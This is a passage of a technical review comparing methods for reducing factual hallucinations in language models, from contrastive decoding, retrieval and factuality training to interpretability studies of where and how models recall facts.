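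The strongest baseline in Chen and colleagues' tests is induce-then-contrast decoding (ICD), which Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*. They fine-tune a copy of a model on false statements so that it hallucinates more, and then favour the tokens to which the original model assigns a higher probability than the copy does. For TruthfulQA, they trained the copy on 10,000 false answers from HaluEval.

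If $p$ is the original model's distribution and $q$ the copy's, each token $v$ gets the score

$$F(v) = \beta \log p(v) - \log q(v),$$

where $\beta$ controls the strength of the contrast. As in DoLa, a cutoff first removes tokens that the original model considers much less probable than its favourite. The table applies this to the question about the capital of Washington State, with invented probabilities and $\beta = 1$.

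| Token | Original model | Hallucinating copy | Original ÷ copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Olympia | 0.35 | 0.10 | 3.50 |
| Tacoma | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.25 |

The original model would answer "Seattle", but ICD answers "Olympia". Suppose instead that the model had never learned the capital and gave Olympia a probability of only 0.01. A cutoff at a tenth of the top probability would remove Olympia, and ICD would answer "Tacoma". ICD can replace a common error with a fact the model has partly learned, but if the model never learned the fact, ICD may only replace one error with another.

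On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ICD raised MC1 from 43.13 to 61.76, a gain of about 152 correct answers, compared with about six for PLI. It more than doubled the running time and doubled memory use to 34,788 MiB, because Chen and colleagues loaded two complete models. Zhang and colleagues report only 1.6 times the original running time and almost no extra memory. They trained the copy with LoRA, which stores the changes to a model as small additional matrices, so the two versions can share most of their weights.

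#### Is the gain general?

The scores on other benchmarks suggest that most of ICD's gain is specific to TruthfulQA.

| Benchmark | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 43.13 → 61.76 | 55.26 → 62.62 |
| FACTOR, news | 70.44 → 71.99 | 74.50 → 75.76 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 59.15 → 60.55 | 60.38 → 60.92 |
| FACTOR, expert | 63.78 → 65.51 | 65.51 → 68.95 |
| StrategyQA | 72.67 → 72.45 | 67.87 → 68.17 |
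| GSM8K | 75.78 → 77.35 | 43.09 → 42.07 |

Llama-3's FACTOR scores rose by only one or two points with ICD. They should have risen by much more if ICD had helped the model recall many more facts. Zhang and colleagues' own tests of Llama-2-7B-Chat fit the same pattern. MC1 rose by 8.7 points, but the share of correct claims in the model's biographies rose by 2.5 points and its MMLU score fell by 0.3.

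One possible reason is that the false answers in HaluEval and TruthfulQA are similar. Both are plausible wrong answers to short questions, so the copy may have learned how such answers are worded as well as what they claim. But training the copy on hallucinated summaries instead still raised MC1 by 7.6 points, so this similarity explains only a little of the gain.

Zhang and colleagues also contrasted Llama-2-7B-Chat with its base model, without training on any false statements, and MC1 rose by 4.2 points. This contrast amplifies whatever post-training changed, including the tendency to correct a popular myth instead of repeating it. Full ICD may work partly by strengthening the same tendency, which TruthfulQA rewards more than the other benchmarks do.

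The contrast also removes much of the penalty that MC1 puts on long answers. With $\beta = 1$, a token to which both versions assign the same probability adds nothing to an answer's score, whereas in ordinary scoring every token lowers it. This can't fully explain the gain, because DoLa has the same property and didn't help newer models. Training the copy on HaluEval's true answers would be a good control. If that raised MC1 by nearly as much, the gain would have little to do with falsehood.

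Later methods create the weaker model differently. *HICD* (2025) argues that earlier work had not checked whether the induced hallucinations were plausible or useful for the contrast. It induces them by spreading out the attention of selected heads. *DHI* (2026) trains the weaker model on true data with a modified objective, so it needs no collection of false statements. Neither method gives the original model new facts.

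### What retrieval adds

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages related to the question and adds the best matches to the prompt. In newer systems, the model writes its own search queries and can search several times. If a passage contains the sentence "Olympia is the capital of Washington", the model only has to read the answer.

Suppose that a search finds the fact with probability $f$, that the model then answers correctly with probability $u$, and that it otherwise answers correctly from memory with probability $m$. Its accuracy is

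$$A = f u + (1-f)\,m.$$

With invented values of $f = 0.90$, $u = 0.95$ and $m = 0.30$, accuracy is 88.5%, compared with 30% from memory alone. Raising $m$ by one point, a little more than PLI's gain on MC1, would raise accuracy by only 0.1 points. Better recall from memory matters much less once a model can search well, unless the same change also helps the model use the text it retrieves.

Tools such as web search can greatly improve accuracy on short factual questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 questions about obscure facts, such as the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. Without tools, GPT-5 answered 50.9% correctly and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 55.3%. With tools, the paper reports "near perfect performance". *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reached 95.1%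 on the original SimpleQA benchmark, the larger set from which the 1,000 questions were chosen. About 3% of that benchmark is faulty, so there is little left to gain.

Search helps less with harder questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the FACTS suite, which includes questions that take two steps to answer. One asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency gave a special designation to a drug identified only by a database number. When the researchers built this set, the Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it. Search was evidently not enough for models that were bad at planning a series of queries. Newer models use search better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% on the whole search benchmark, where models averaged three to five searches per question.

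The suite also tests the same 15 models from memory. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on that part. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6%, compared with 73.2% on the search part. The difference between Claude's two scores doesn't measure how much search helps, because the two parts use different questions and the researchers removed from the search part any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

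### Errors that survive a search

*HalluHard* tests models on longer conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Except on programming questions, models must cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge looks up the source and checks whether it supports the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it, the best result of any model tested, though stronger models have come out since.

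The reduction partly reflects the benchmark's rules. A claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source doesn't exist, even when the claim is true. A model without search has to cite from memory. Fan and colleagues found that after a search, the more persistent problem was that models cited a real and relevant source but added details it doesn't contain. In one case, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although its makers chose questions whose answers shouldn't change.

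Such errors are failures to read or report a source accurately, so better recall of stored facts wouldn't fix them. They also occur when the model doesn't need to search. Another part of the FACTS suite gives models a document and tells them to answer only from it, and the best score was 74.2%.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that web search helped five Qwen3 models detect, locate and correct hallucinations. Weaker models gained more than stronger ones, but even with search they could still do worse than the best models without it. The search results were sometimes incomplete or irrelevant, and weaker models had trouble filtering them.

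Retrieval can even make a model answer falsely when its memory is correct. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) presents a decoding method that makes models follow the passage in their prompt more closely, and according to its ethics statement they do so "even when the passage states a false fact". Following sources more closely makes a model more accurate only if the sources are right. In the formula, a misleading page can push accuracy after a failed search below $m$.

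### Fine-tuning on true statements

Training a model on true statements can make it less factual. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 3,500 accurate biographies from Wikipedia. They then used FActScore, a test that splits each biography a model writes into single claims and measures the share supported by a reference source.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Requests answered | Claims per biography | Claims supported |
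|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 28.6 | 23.6% |
| Chat | 37.5% | 45.7 | 63.8% |
| Chat, trained on true biographies | 99.5% | 29.5 | 28.7% |
| Chat with ICD | 36.1% | 46.6 | 66.3% |

Before the training, the chat model mostly declined to write about people it knew little about. The training apparently removed this habit, and the model then behaved almost like the base model. Multiplying the columns gives a rough estimate that, for every 100 requests, unsupported claims rose from about 620 to 2,090 while supported ones fell from about 1,090 to 840. Because supported claims fell, the training must have worsened the answers the model already gave as well as adding weak ones about obscure people.

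Zhang and colleagues suggest that this kind of training teaches a model to answer every question, whether or not it knows the answer. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied the problem more directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) by varying the share of training questions whose answers the model didn't already know. The model learned these answers more slowly than the rest, and as it learned them, it made more errors about facts it had known before. Stopping the training early limited these errors.

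Later work tries to avoid this problem. Prereq-Tune uses two LoRA adapters, one to learn facts and the other to learn a skill such as writing biographies, so that practising the skill doesn't also teach the model to make up facts. Active Reading (2025) aims to add missing facts by having the model write varied study material about a set of documents and then train on it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way did better on SimpleQA than the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Fine-tuning can therefore add facts, but it takes far more text than a few thousand examples.

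### Training a model to prefer factual answers

Preference training avoids much of the problem because the model learns from its own answers. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues had a model write several answers to the same request. An automatic system then estimated how many claims in each answer were true, and the researchers trained the model to prefer the more accurate answer in each pair. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

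$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right).$$

$y^+$ is the more factual answer and $y^-$ the less factual one, $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ is the model in training. $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $\lambda$ controls how close the trained model stays to the original. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the more factual answer and halves the probability of the less factual one, the bracket becomes $\log 4$ and, with $\lambda = 1$, the loss falls to 0.22.

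The method reduced the rate of factual errors in biographies by 58%. It needs no human ratings, and answers take no longer to generate after training.

DPO treats each answer as a whole. The better of two biographies can contain a false sentence, and training then makes that sentence more probable too. Mask-DPO (2025) ignores false sentences in the preferred answer and true ones in the rejected answer. It raised an 8-billion-parameter model's factuality score from 49% to 78%, above that of a 70-billion-parameter model. These gains are much larger than PLI's, although the tests are different and closer to the task the models trained on.

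Reinforcement learning uses a numerical reward instead of pairs of answers. KnowRL (2025) checks the facts in a model's reasoning step by step and includes the result in the reward, which cut incorrect outputs by 20.3 percentage points. TruthRL (2025) rewards abstention more directly, giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong one. It reports fewer hallucinations than training that only distinguishes right from wrong answers.

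Reinforcement learning can also make hallucination worse. Fan and colleagues cite a warning from Song and colleagues (2025) that it can make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. The effect depends largely on the reward given for answering "I don't know".

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks encourage guessing, because they give the same score of zero to a wrong answer and to "I don't know". A model that has a 5% chance of being right then gains by answering. They propose telling the model in advance that it will lose points for errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a model with a probability $p$ of being right should answer only when

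$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when } p > t.$$

With $t = 0.75$, an error loses 3 points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 75%. TruthRL's reward corresponds to $t = 0.5$.

Accuracy alone does not separate wrong answers from declined questions, and the FACTS results for answering from memory show how much this matters. Cheng and colleagues report the share of questions each model answered correctly and the share it declined. The third column is the remainder, and the last is the share correct minus the share wrong.

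| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 41.1 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 31.0 | 24.7 |
| o4 mini | 20.4 | 10.5 | 69.1 | −48.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.3 | 45.1 | 34.6 | −14.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 16.4 | −0.4 |

o4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 have the same accuracy, but o4 mini gave twice as many wrong answers. GPT-5 mini has the lowest accuracy of the five models and the fewest wrong answers.

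Some benchmarks report an F1 score to reduce this problem, but it still rewards a good deal of guessing. F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over the attempted ones. If a model attempts a share $a$ of the questions and answers a share $c$ of all questions correctly, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{1+a}.$$

Answering one more question raises the F1 score whenever the chance of being right is above $F_1/2$. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 55.6 on *SimpleQA Verified*, so it would raise its score by attempting any question it had more than a 28% chance of answering correctly.

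None of Chen and colleagues' four benchmarks would show whether PLI affects guessing. TruthfulQA's MC scores and FACTOR only compare the probabilities of fixed answers, and a blind guess on StrategyQA has a 50% chance of earning a point. If the blended layers made a model more confident in both its true and its false answers, its scores could stay the same while its hallucinations became harder to spot.

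### Decoding and fine-tuning on the same model

A few studies have compared layer-based decoding with fine-tuning. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) includes results for LLaMA-7B with DoLa and for the same model after Alpaca fine-tuning, which teaches it to follow instructions.

| Version of LLaMA-7B | MC1 | FACTOR, news | FACTOR, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
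| Unmodified | 23.62 | 58.40 | 58.55 |
| Alpaca fine-tuning | 26.93 | 58.20 | 57.11 |
| DoLa | 31.95 | 61.68 | 61.96 |

DoLa did better on all three tests. But Alpaca training isn't meant to improve factual accuracy, and LLaMA-7B is an early base model, the kind DoLa helps most.

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) is a newer comparison that uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PLI's main test model. The model wrote answers to TruthfulQA questions, and a larger model judged whether each answer was both truthful and informative. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to ordinary decoding on the same questions.

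| Method | Questions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 200 | −1.0 |
| ITI, best setting | 100 | −2.0 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 100 | −10.0 |
| Slightly random decoding (temperature 0.3) | 817 | +1.0 |
| Reasoning in writing before answering | 200 | +12.0 |

Neither DoLa nor fine-tuning helped, and asking the model to reason first worked much better than either. The fine-tuning result is weak evidence about factuality training in general, because it comes from one small adapter and not from the preference methods described above. It is also imprecise, since Sun's 95% interval for another adapter on the first 100 questions extended nine points in each direction. The DoLa result comes from Sun's own version of the method, because the official code didn't work with Llama-3.

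Sun's experiments also show that fine-tuning can appear to work when the training data contains test questions. An adapter trained on TruthfulQA data that included 27% of the test questions gained 7.5 points, while one trained on 512 HaluEval pairs lost 2.0 points. The two runs also generated their answers differently, so the overlap may not explain the whole gap.

The choice of judge matters too. When the model criticised and revised its own answers, its score rose by 3.1 points according to the original judge, Llama-3.3-70B, but fell by 3.9 according to GPT-6 Astra, which scored the same answers. Sun couldn't rescore the written-reasoning answers with a second judge because they were lost. However, written reasoning also raised accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of ordinary factual recall, from 75.6% to 81.2%. This agrees with Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning recovers many facts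 a model has stored but can't state directly.

### Gains, costs and access

The next table shows the size of each reported gain, but the gains can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different tests and models.

| Method | Reported gain | Added cost | Data needed | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLI | 0.6 to 0.8 points on MC1, three models | 6–12% more time | none | yes |
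| DoLa | 6.6 points on MC1 for LLaMA-7B, little or none on newer models | 1–8% more time | a few examples to choose settings | yes |
| ICD | 18.6 points on MC1 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, under 2 on its other tests | a training run, then about twice the time and up to twice the memory | about 10,000 false answers | yes |
| Web search | hallucination rate from about 60% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 | several searches and a longer prompt | a search engine or document collection | no |
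| Preference training | 58% fewer errors in biographies | a training run | the model's own answers and a way to check them | yes, or a provider's tuning service |
| Reinforcement learning (KnowRL) | 20.3 points fewer incorrect outputs | a longer training run | questions and a way to check facts | yes, or a provider's tuning service |
| Written reasoning | 5.6 points on TriviaQA for Llama-3-8B-Instruct | usually more tokens per answer | none | no |

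PLI and DoLa take little compute to run and need almost no data, and Chuang and colleagues promote DoLa as needing neither retrieval nor fine-tuning. But both methods require access to the model's internals. People who use a closed model through an app or an API can't insert layers or read hidden states, and many providers don't release the token probabilities that ICD needs. Only the companies that run these models could apply such methods. Their customers can instead add documents to the prompt, turn on search or ask for written reasoning, and some providers will fine-tune a model on a customer's data.

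That leaves inserted layers with a fairly narrow use, in open models that have to answer without a document collection and whose users can't afford to train them. Even then, it is better to try having the model write out its reasoning first, because this has raised scores on a test of factual recall and anyone can turn it off. If the gains from inserted layers turn out to be real, they would be more attractive where answers have to be short and fast.

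## Interventions that locate where facts are recalled

An inserted layer can help a model answer from memory only if it comes where it can still affect recall. To find which layers supply a fact, researchers change or remove part of a model's internal activity while it runs and observe the effect on the answer. Read-outs show only when an answer becomes visible, and benchmark scores show only whether an added layer helped. The intervention results suggest that the lower layers gather information about a subject at the position of its name, and that the upper layers then move the relevant piece to the end of the prompt. A late insertion like PLI's could help move the answer, but it comes too late to help with most of the gathering.

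### Causal tracing on one prompt

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing, which runs the same prompt three times. Take "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a model should complete with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
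2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell what the prompt is about.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back one saved hidden state, at one position and one layer, and let the model continue from there.

If the restored state brings "Seattle" back, it must carry information that the answer depends on. The method compares two differences in the probability of the right answer, the total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the restored state:

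$$\mathrm{TE} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced this prompt and found that noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.501 (an invented figure), the indirect effect would be 0.5, or 54% of the total effect.

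Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss, but only when that state was at the last token of the subject (the "le" of "Needle"). Restoring states in the late layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from them.

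The researchers then restored the outputs of the MLPs and of attention separately. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. They also restored a hidden state while holding the later MLPs at that position to their corrupted outputs. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. The MLPs in between evidently turn a representation of the name into something closer to the fact. Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle-layer MLP recognises the subject and adds some of its properties, and that attention in higher layers copies the accumulated result to the end of the prompt.

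A trace shows only roughly which layers recall a fact, because researchers usually restore the MLP outputs of several neighbouring layers together. It shows which states are enough to recover the answer despite the noise, but the model may normally use other states too.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in all four of the newer models it covers. Recall was spread more widely in the masked diffusion models among them, which fill in hidden tokens instead of always writing from left to right.

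### Why a traced layer need not be the best one to edit

Meng and colleagues tested their theory by rewriting facts. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the output matrix $W$ of one MLP as a store of keys and values. The key $k$ is the vector that the MLP computes for "Space Needle", and the value $v$ is an output that makes the model answer "Paris". ROME changes the matrix to

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top},$$

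where the vector $\Lambda$ makes $\hat W k$ equal to $v$, and $C$ summarises the keys of ordinary text so that the edit disturbs other facts as little as possible. On a standard editing test, the new answer came out 99.8% of the time.

This looks like strong evidence that the edited layer had stored the fact. Hase and colleagues tested whether editing a fact works best where tracing locates it, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, recalled correctly. They scored each edit by dividing the increase in the new answer's probability by the largest increase possible. If the new answer is "Paris" and its probability rises from 0.02 to 0.99, the score is 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

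Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method usually edit. Some appeared in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. Yet edits at layer 6 scored 99% on average, and their success had a slight negative correlation with the tracing effect at that layer (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success across layers, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

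Those two percentages make the contrast look sharper than it is. ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation was between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact. The choice of layer then explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

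Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that several other layers have added. The hidden state is a running total of the layers' outputs, so a large enough contribution from almost any layer can change the answer. This is another reason a gain from PLI's late layers would not show that facts form there.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) also objects that many causal traces lack a clear division between early MLPs and late attention, and that ROME's edits often fail to carry over when the question uses a synonym or reverses the relation. An edit that changes the model's answer for the capital of Canada to Rome may therefore alter word patterns more than knowledge.

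### From the subject to the answer

Causal tracing shows where information is, but not how it reaches the answer. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examined how it does so in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models correctly completed with "Apple".

The researchers blocked attention from the last position to selected earlier positions, a method they call attention knockout. They did this in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Attention applies a softmax to a set of scores, so setting a score to $-\infty$ gives that position a weight of zero. Information can pass directly between positions only through attention, so a drop in the answer's probability shows that important information was passing between those positions at the blocked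 layers.

Blocking the words outside the subject, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered the answer's probability by 35–45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and this effect peaked at higher layers. The relation therefore reaches the last position before the crucial information about the subject does.

Next, Geva and colleagues examined the subject's last token. They took the 50 most probable tokens in its read-out at each layer and measured the share that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose to nearly 50% in later layers. For "Iron Man", the tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Switching off ten consecutive MLPs in the early layers cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. The early MLPs therefore seem to add many of the subject's attributes to the token's representation before the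 model selects the one needed to answer the question.

Attention usually selects the answer. In 68.2% of prompts, the attention update in at least one layer had the final answer as its top token at the last position, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. The correct attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average when the subject's representation was read out directly, so attention was not simply copying a finished answer. When the researchers gave attention the subject's representation from an earlier layer, it extracted the answer up to 50% less often, which shows that extraction depends on the enrichment of that representation.

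This sequence offers a simple explanation for the late changes in names that DoLa relies on. "Apple" may not become probable at the last position until attention brings it there, even if most of the recall happened in lower layers.

Upper layers may also supply some facts, so the lower MLPs may not be the model's only store of them. In 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, an attention head's weights directly linked the subject to that answer. About 150 heads had such links, mostly in layers 24 to 45 of 48. The comparison uses an approximation that ignores context.

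### Skipping and swapping layers

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested how many of the layers involved in recalling a fact a model could do without. They used 2,000 prompts each for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

They first froze the subject's hidden state by copying the state for "Angela Merkel" after some layer into all the layers above, so that those layers could read it but not develop it further. To give answers such as "German", Llama-3.1-8B needed to process the subject up to layer 4.6 of 32 on average, and Qwen3-8B up to layer 8.0 of 36. A few facts needed processing up to layer 15 or even 20.

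The researchers then looked for layers they could skip below that point. They passed the subject's state directly from one chosen layer to another and filled the layers in between with activity from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel. The model usually needed several layers, but not always adjacent ones. At least one layer was unnecessary for 33% of facts in Llama and 79% in Qwen.

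Most facts also had a backup route. When the search could use all the layers, it found a different working set for 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These sets were longer and ended, on average, at layer 13.9 in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. It isn't clear that the models use these backup routes in normal operation. Their depth also depended on the test. Without the activity from the Gates prompt, they ended about three or four layers later, while the main routes hardly changed.

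These results are particularly relevant to PLI because Llama-3.1-8B is closely related to its main test model. If the subject's state is usually ready by layer 5, new layers added after layers 24 and 28 don't help with that part of recall. They could still affect the last position, where attention extracts the answer.

Redundancy also makes it harder to interpret any experiment that deletes a layer from the whole model. If the model still gives the same answer, the deleted layer may have contributed nothing, or another layer may have compensated for its removal. The backup routes that Hochman and colleagues describe make the second explanation plausible for facts.

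Swapping layers tests whether a layer has to be in a particular place. Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that changing the order of transformer layers has little effect, and they conjecture that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage. Both findings could be right if only nearby layers can be swapped without great damage. Sukthanker and Cameron's loops in Qwen3-8B are consistent with this, since they worked in the middle of the stack but not at the start. These results require only that the layers work with similar hidden states, not that they hold the same facts.

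### Back-patching: recall that comes too late

Questions that combine two facts are a better test of whether a model can run out of layers. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon and then recall that his spouse was Yoko Ono. If it identifies Lennon only in a high layer, the computation may have already passed the layers that could have recalled who his spouse was.

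Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, built a set of 82,020 such questions. They discarded any that a model answered correctly with part of the question missing (for example, "The spouse of Imagine is"), because the model could answer these by a shortcut. They then selected questions that the model got wrong even though it answered both single-fact questions correctly, so missing knowledge alone can't explain these failures.

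The researchers used Patchscopes to see when the model identified Lennon. This method inserts a hidden state into a different prompt that leads the model to describe what the state represents. They found Lennon in the hidden states at the word "Imagine", mostly in early layers, and the final answer in those at the end of the prompt, in later layers. In Llama-3-8B, the intermediate name (such as Lennon) first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. Four of the six models tested showed this delay when they failed, but in the other two the name appeared slightly earlier.

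In the main experiment, back-patching, the researchers save the hidden state at one position after a high layer, say 20. They then run the same prompt again and insert the saved state at a lower layer, say 8, so that layers 9 to 20 process it a second time. The table shows the share of questions the model originally got wrong for which back-patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

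| Model | Layers | Failed questions | Corrected by patching at "Imagine" | Corrected by patching at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 351 | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 413 | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 371 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 595 | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 202 | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 372 | 63.2% | 61.8% |

Back-patching results are the most direct support for the idea that some recall comes too late. Back-patching lets earlier layers process a state that would normally reach only the later ones, without adding facts, training or weights. When this produces the right answer, the earlier layers may well contain something that the later layers lack.

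However, the percentages are upper bounds, because a question counts as corrected if any pair of a higher and a lower layer gives the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. A control with random changes of the same size would show how much of the success comes from trying so many changes. The same problem affects the finding that back-patching kept all the originally correct answers, since only one of the hundreds of pairs had to leave each answer correct. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't practical without a way to choose the layers in advance, and they expect written reasoning to work far better.

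Back-patching also supports loops more than it supports PLI, because it sends a state back to layers that may hold the missing fact. PLI's new layer after layer 24 is nearly a copy of layer 25, so the state does not pass through layer 10 again.

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) applies a similar argument to models that answer questions about pictures. These models have to recognise what a picture shows before they can recall a fact about it. In three such models, copying in MLP activity from the original text-only model restored some of the lost accuracy, and this worked best in the early layers.

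Models combine facts in a less strict order than back-patching might suggest. On two-step questions, *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) matches the findings of Biran and colleagues. Information about the intermediate name peaks at layers 15 to 17, and information about the answer peaks at layers 21 to 24. But in *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in longer chains. On four-step questions that Llama-3-8B answered correctly, Patchscopes could decode the final answer at the last position from layer 4.2 on average, and the first intermediate name at the subject only from layer 5.6.

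Liu and colleagues argue that models recall many possible answers early and select among them later, instead of completing one step at a time. An answer that appears early could be partly a guess based on the type of question. They saw no such reversal in two-step questions, so their finding limits how far we can generalise from the back-patching results but doesn't contradict them.

### Failed enrichment and failed extraction

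Most of the experiments above trace facts that a model gets right. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, asked which stage fails when a model gets a simple fact wrong. They read out the MLP outputs at the subject's last token. If the right answer didn't reach the top 1% of the vocabulary in any layer, they counted the error as failed enrichment. Otherwise, they assumed the model had the information but failed to extract it.

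| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Pythia-6.9B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Errors from failed enrichment | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Errors from failed extraction | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

The test for successful enrichment is lenient. For Llama-2, the right answer only has to be among the top 320 tokens in one of 32 layers. A common answer such as "London" could rank that high because the subject is British, even if the model never learned that fact about the subject. The figures for failed extraction are therefore probably too high.

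An intervention by Yu and colleagues supports the distinction between failed enrichment and failed extraction. They added noise to the subject until the model preferred the right answer, then swapped individual MLP and attention outputs between this run and the original one. MLPs in lower layers had the most influence on errors they had labelled failed enrichment, and attention in upper layers had the most influence on those they had labelled failed extraction.

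PLI's layer positions should be best suited to fixing failed extraction, because each new layer adds another round of attention in the upper part of the stack. Llama-2-7B-Chat is also one of PLI's test models. If most of its factual errors come from upper attention and another round could correct many of them, its FACTOR scores should have risen clearly, but they barely changed. One possible reason is that a near-copy of layer 25 contains much the same attention heads, which may select the same wrong attribute again. Yu and colleagues found that in these errors the subject was usually more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one.

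They also found that, for extraction errors, 55% of the random noise samples made the right answer more probable than the model's original one, compared with 14% for errors from failed enrichment. Almost any disturbance could therefore produce some of the corrections seen with inserted layers or back-patches.

Some errors start in much earlier layers. In *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied questions with a false premise, such as one that assumes Albert Einstein received his Nobel Prize for 1920 instead of 1921. They chose 1,001 facts about films that Llama-2-13B-Chat could state when asked directly, and turned them into 4,004 questions with false premises. The model answered only 24.3% of these correctly.

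To find the cause, the researchers replaced the false detail in the question with a meaningless placeholder and saved the output of every attention head. They then reran the original question, substituting the saved outputs one head at a time. In the 7-billion-parameter version, a few heads, mostly in the lower half of the layers and around the false detail, had far more influence than the others. Restraining about 1% of all heads raised accuracy by nearly 20%.

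The influential heads whose attention patterns Yuan and colleagues examined attended mainly to nearby words, but Luo and colleagues reduced hallucinations by making shallow layers attend more to nearby words. The two results concern different kinds of error, but they suggest that no single attention pattern in the early layers is best for factual accuracy. For false-premise errors, a new layer near the output would also have to undo a disturbance that has already affected the computations of many layers.

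### Features for known and unknown names

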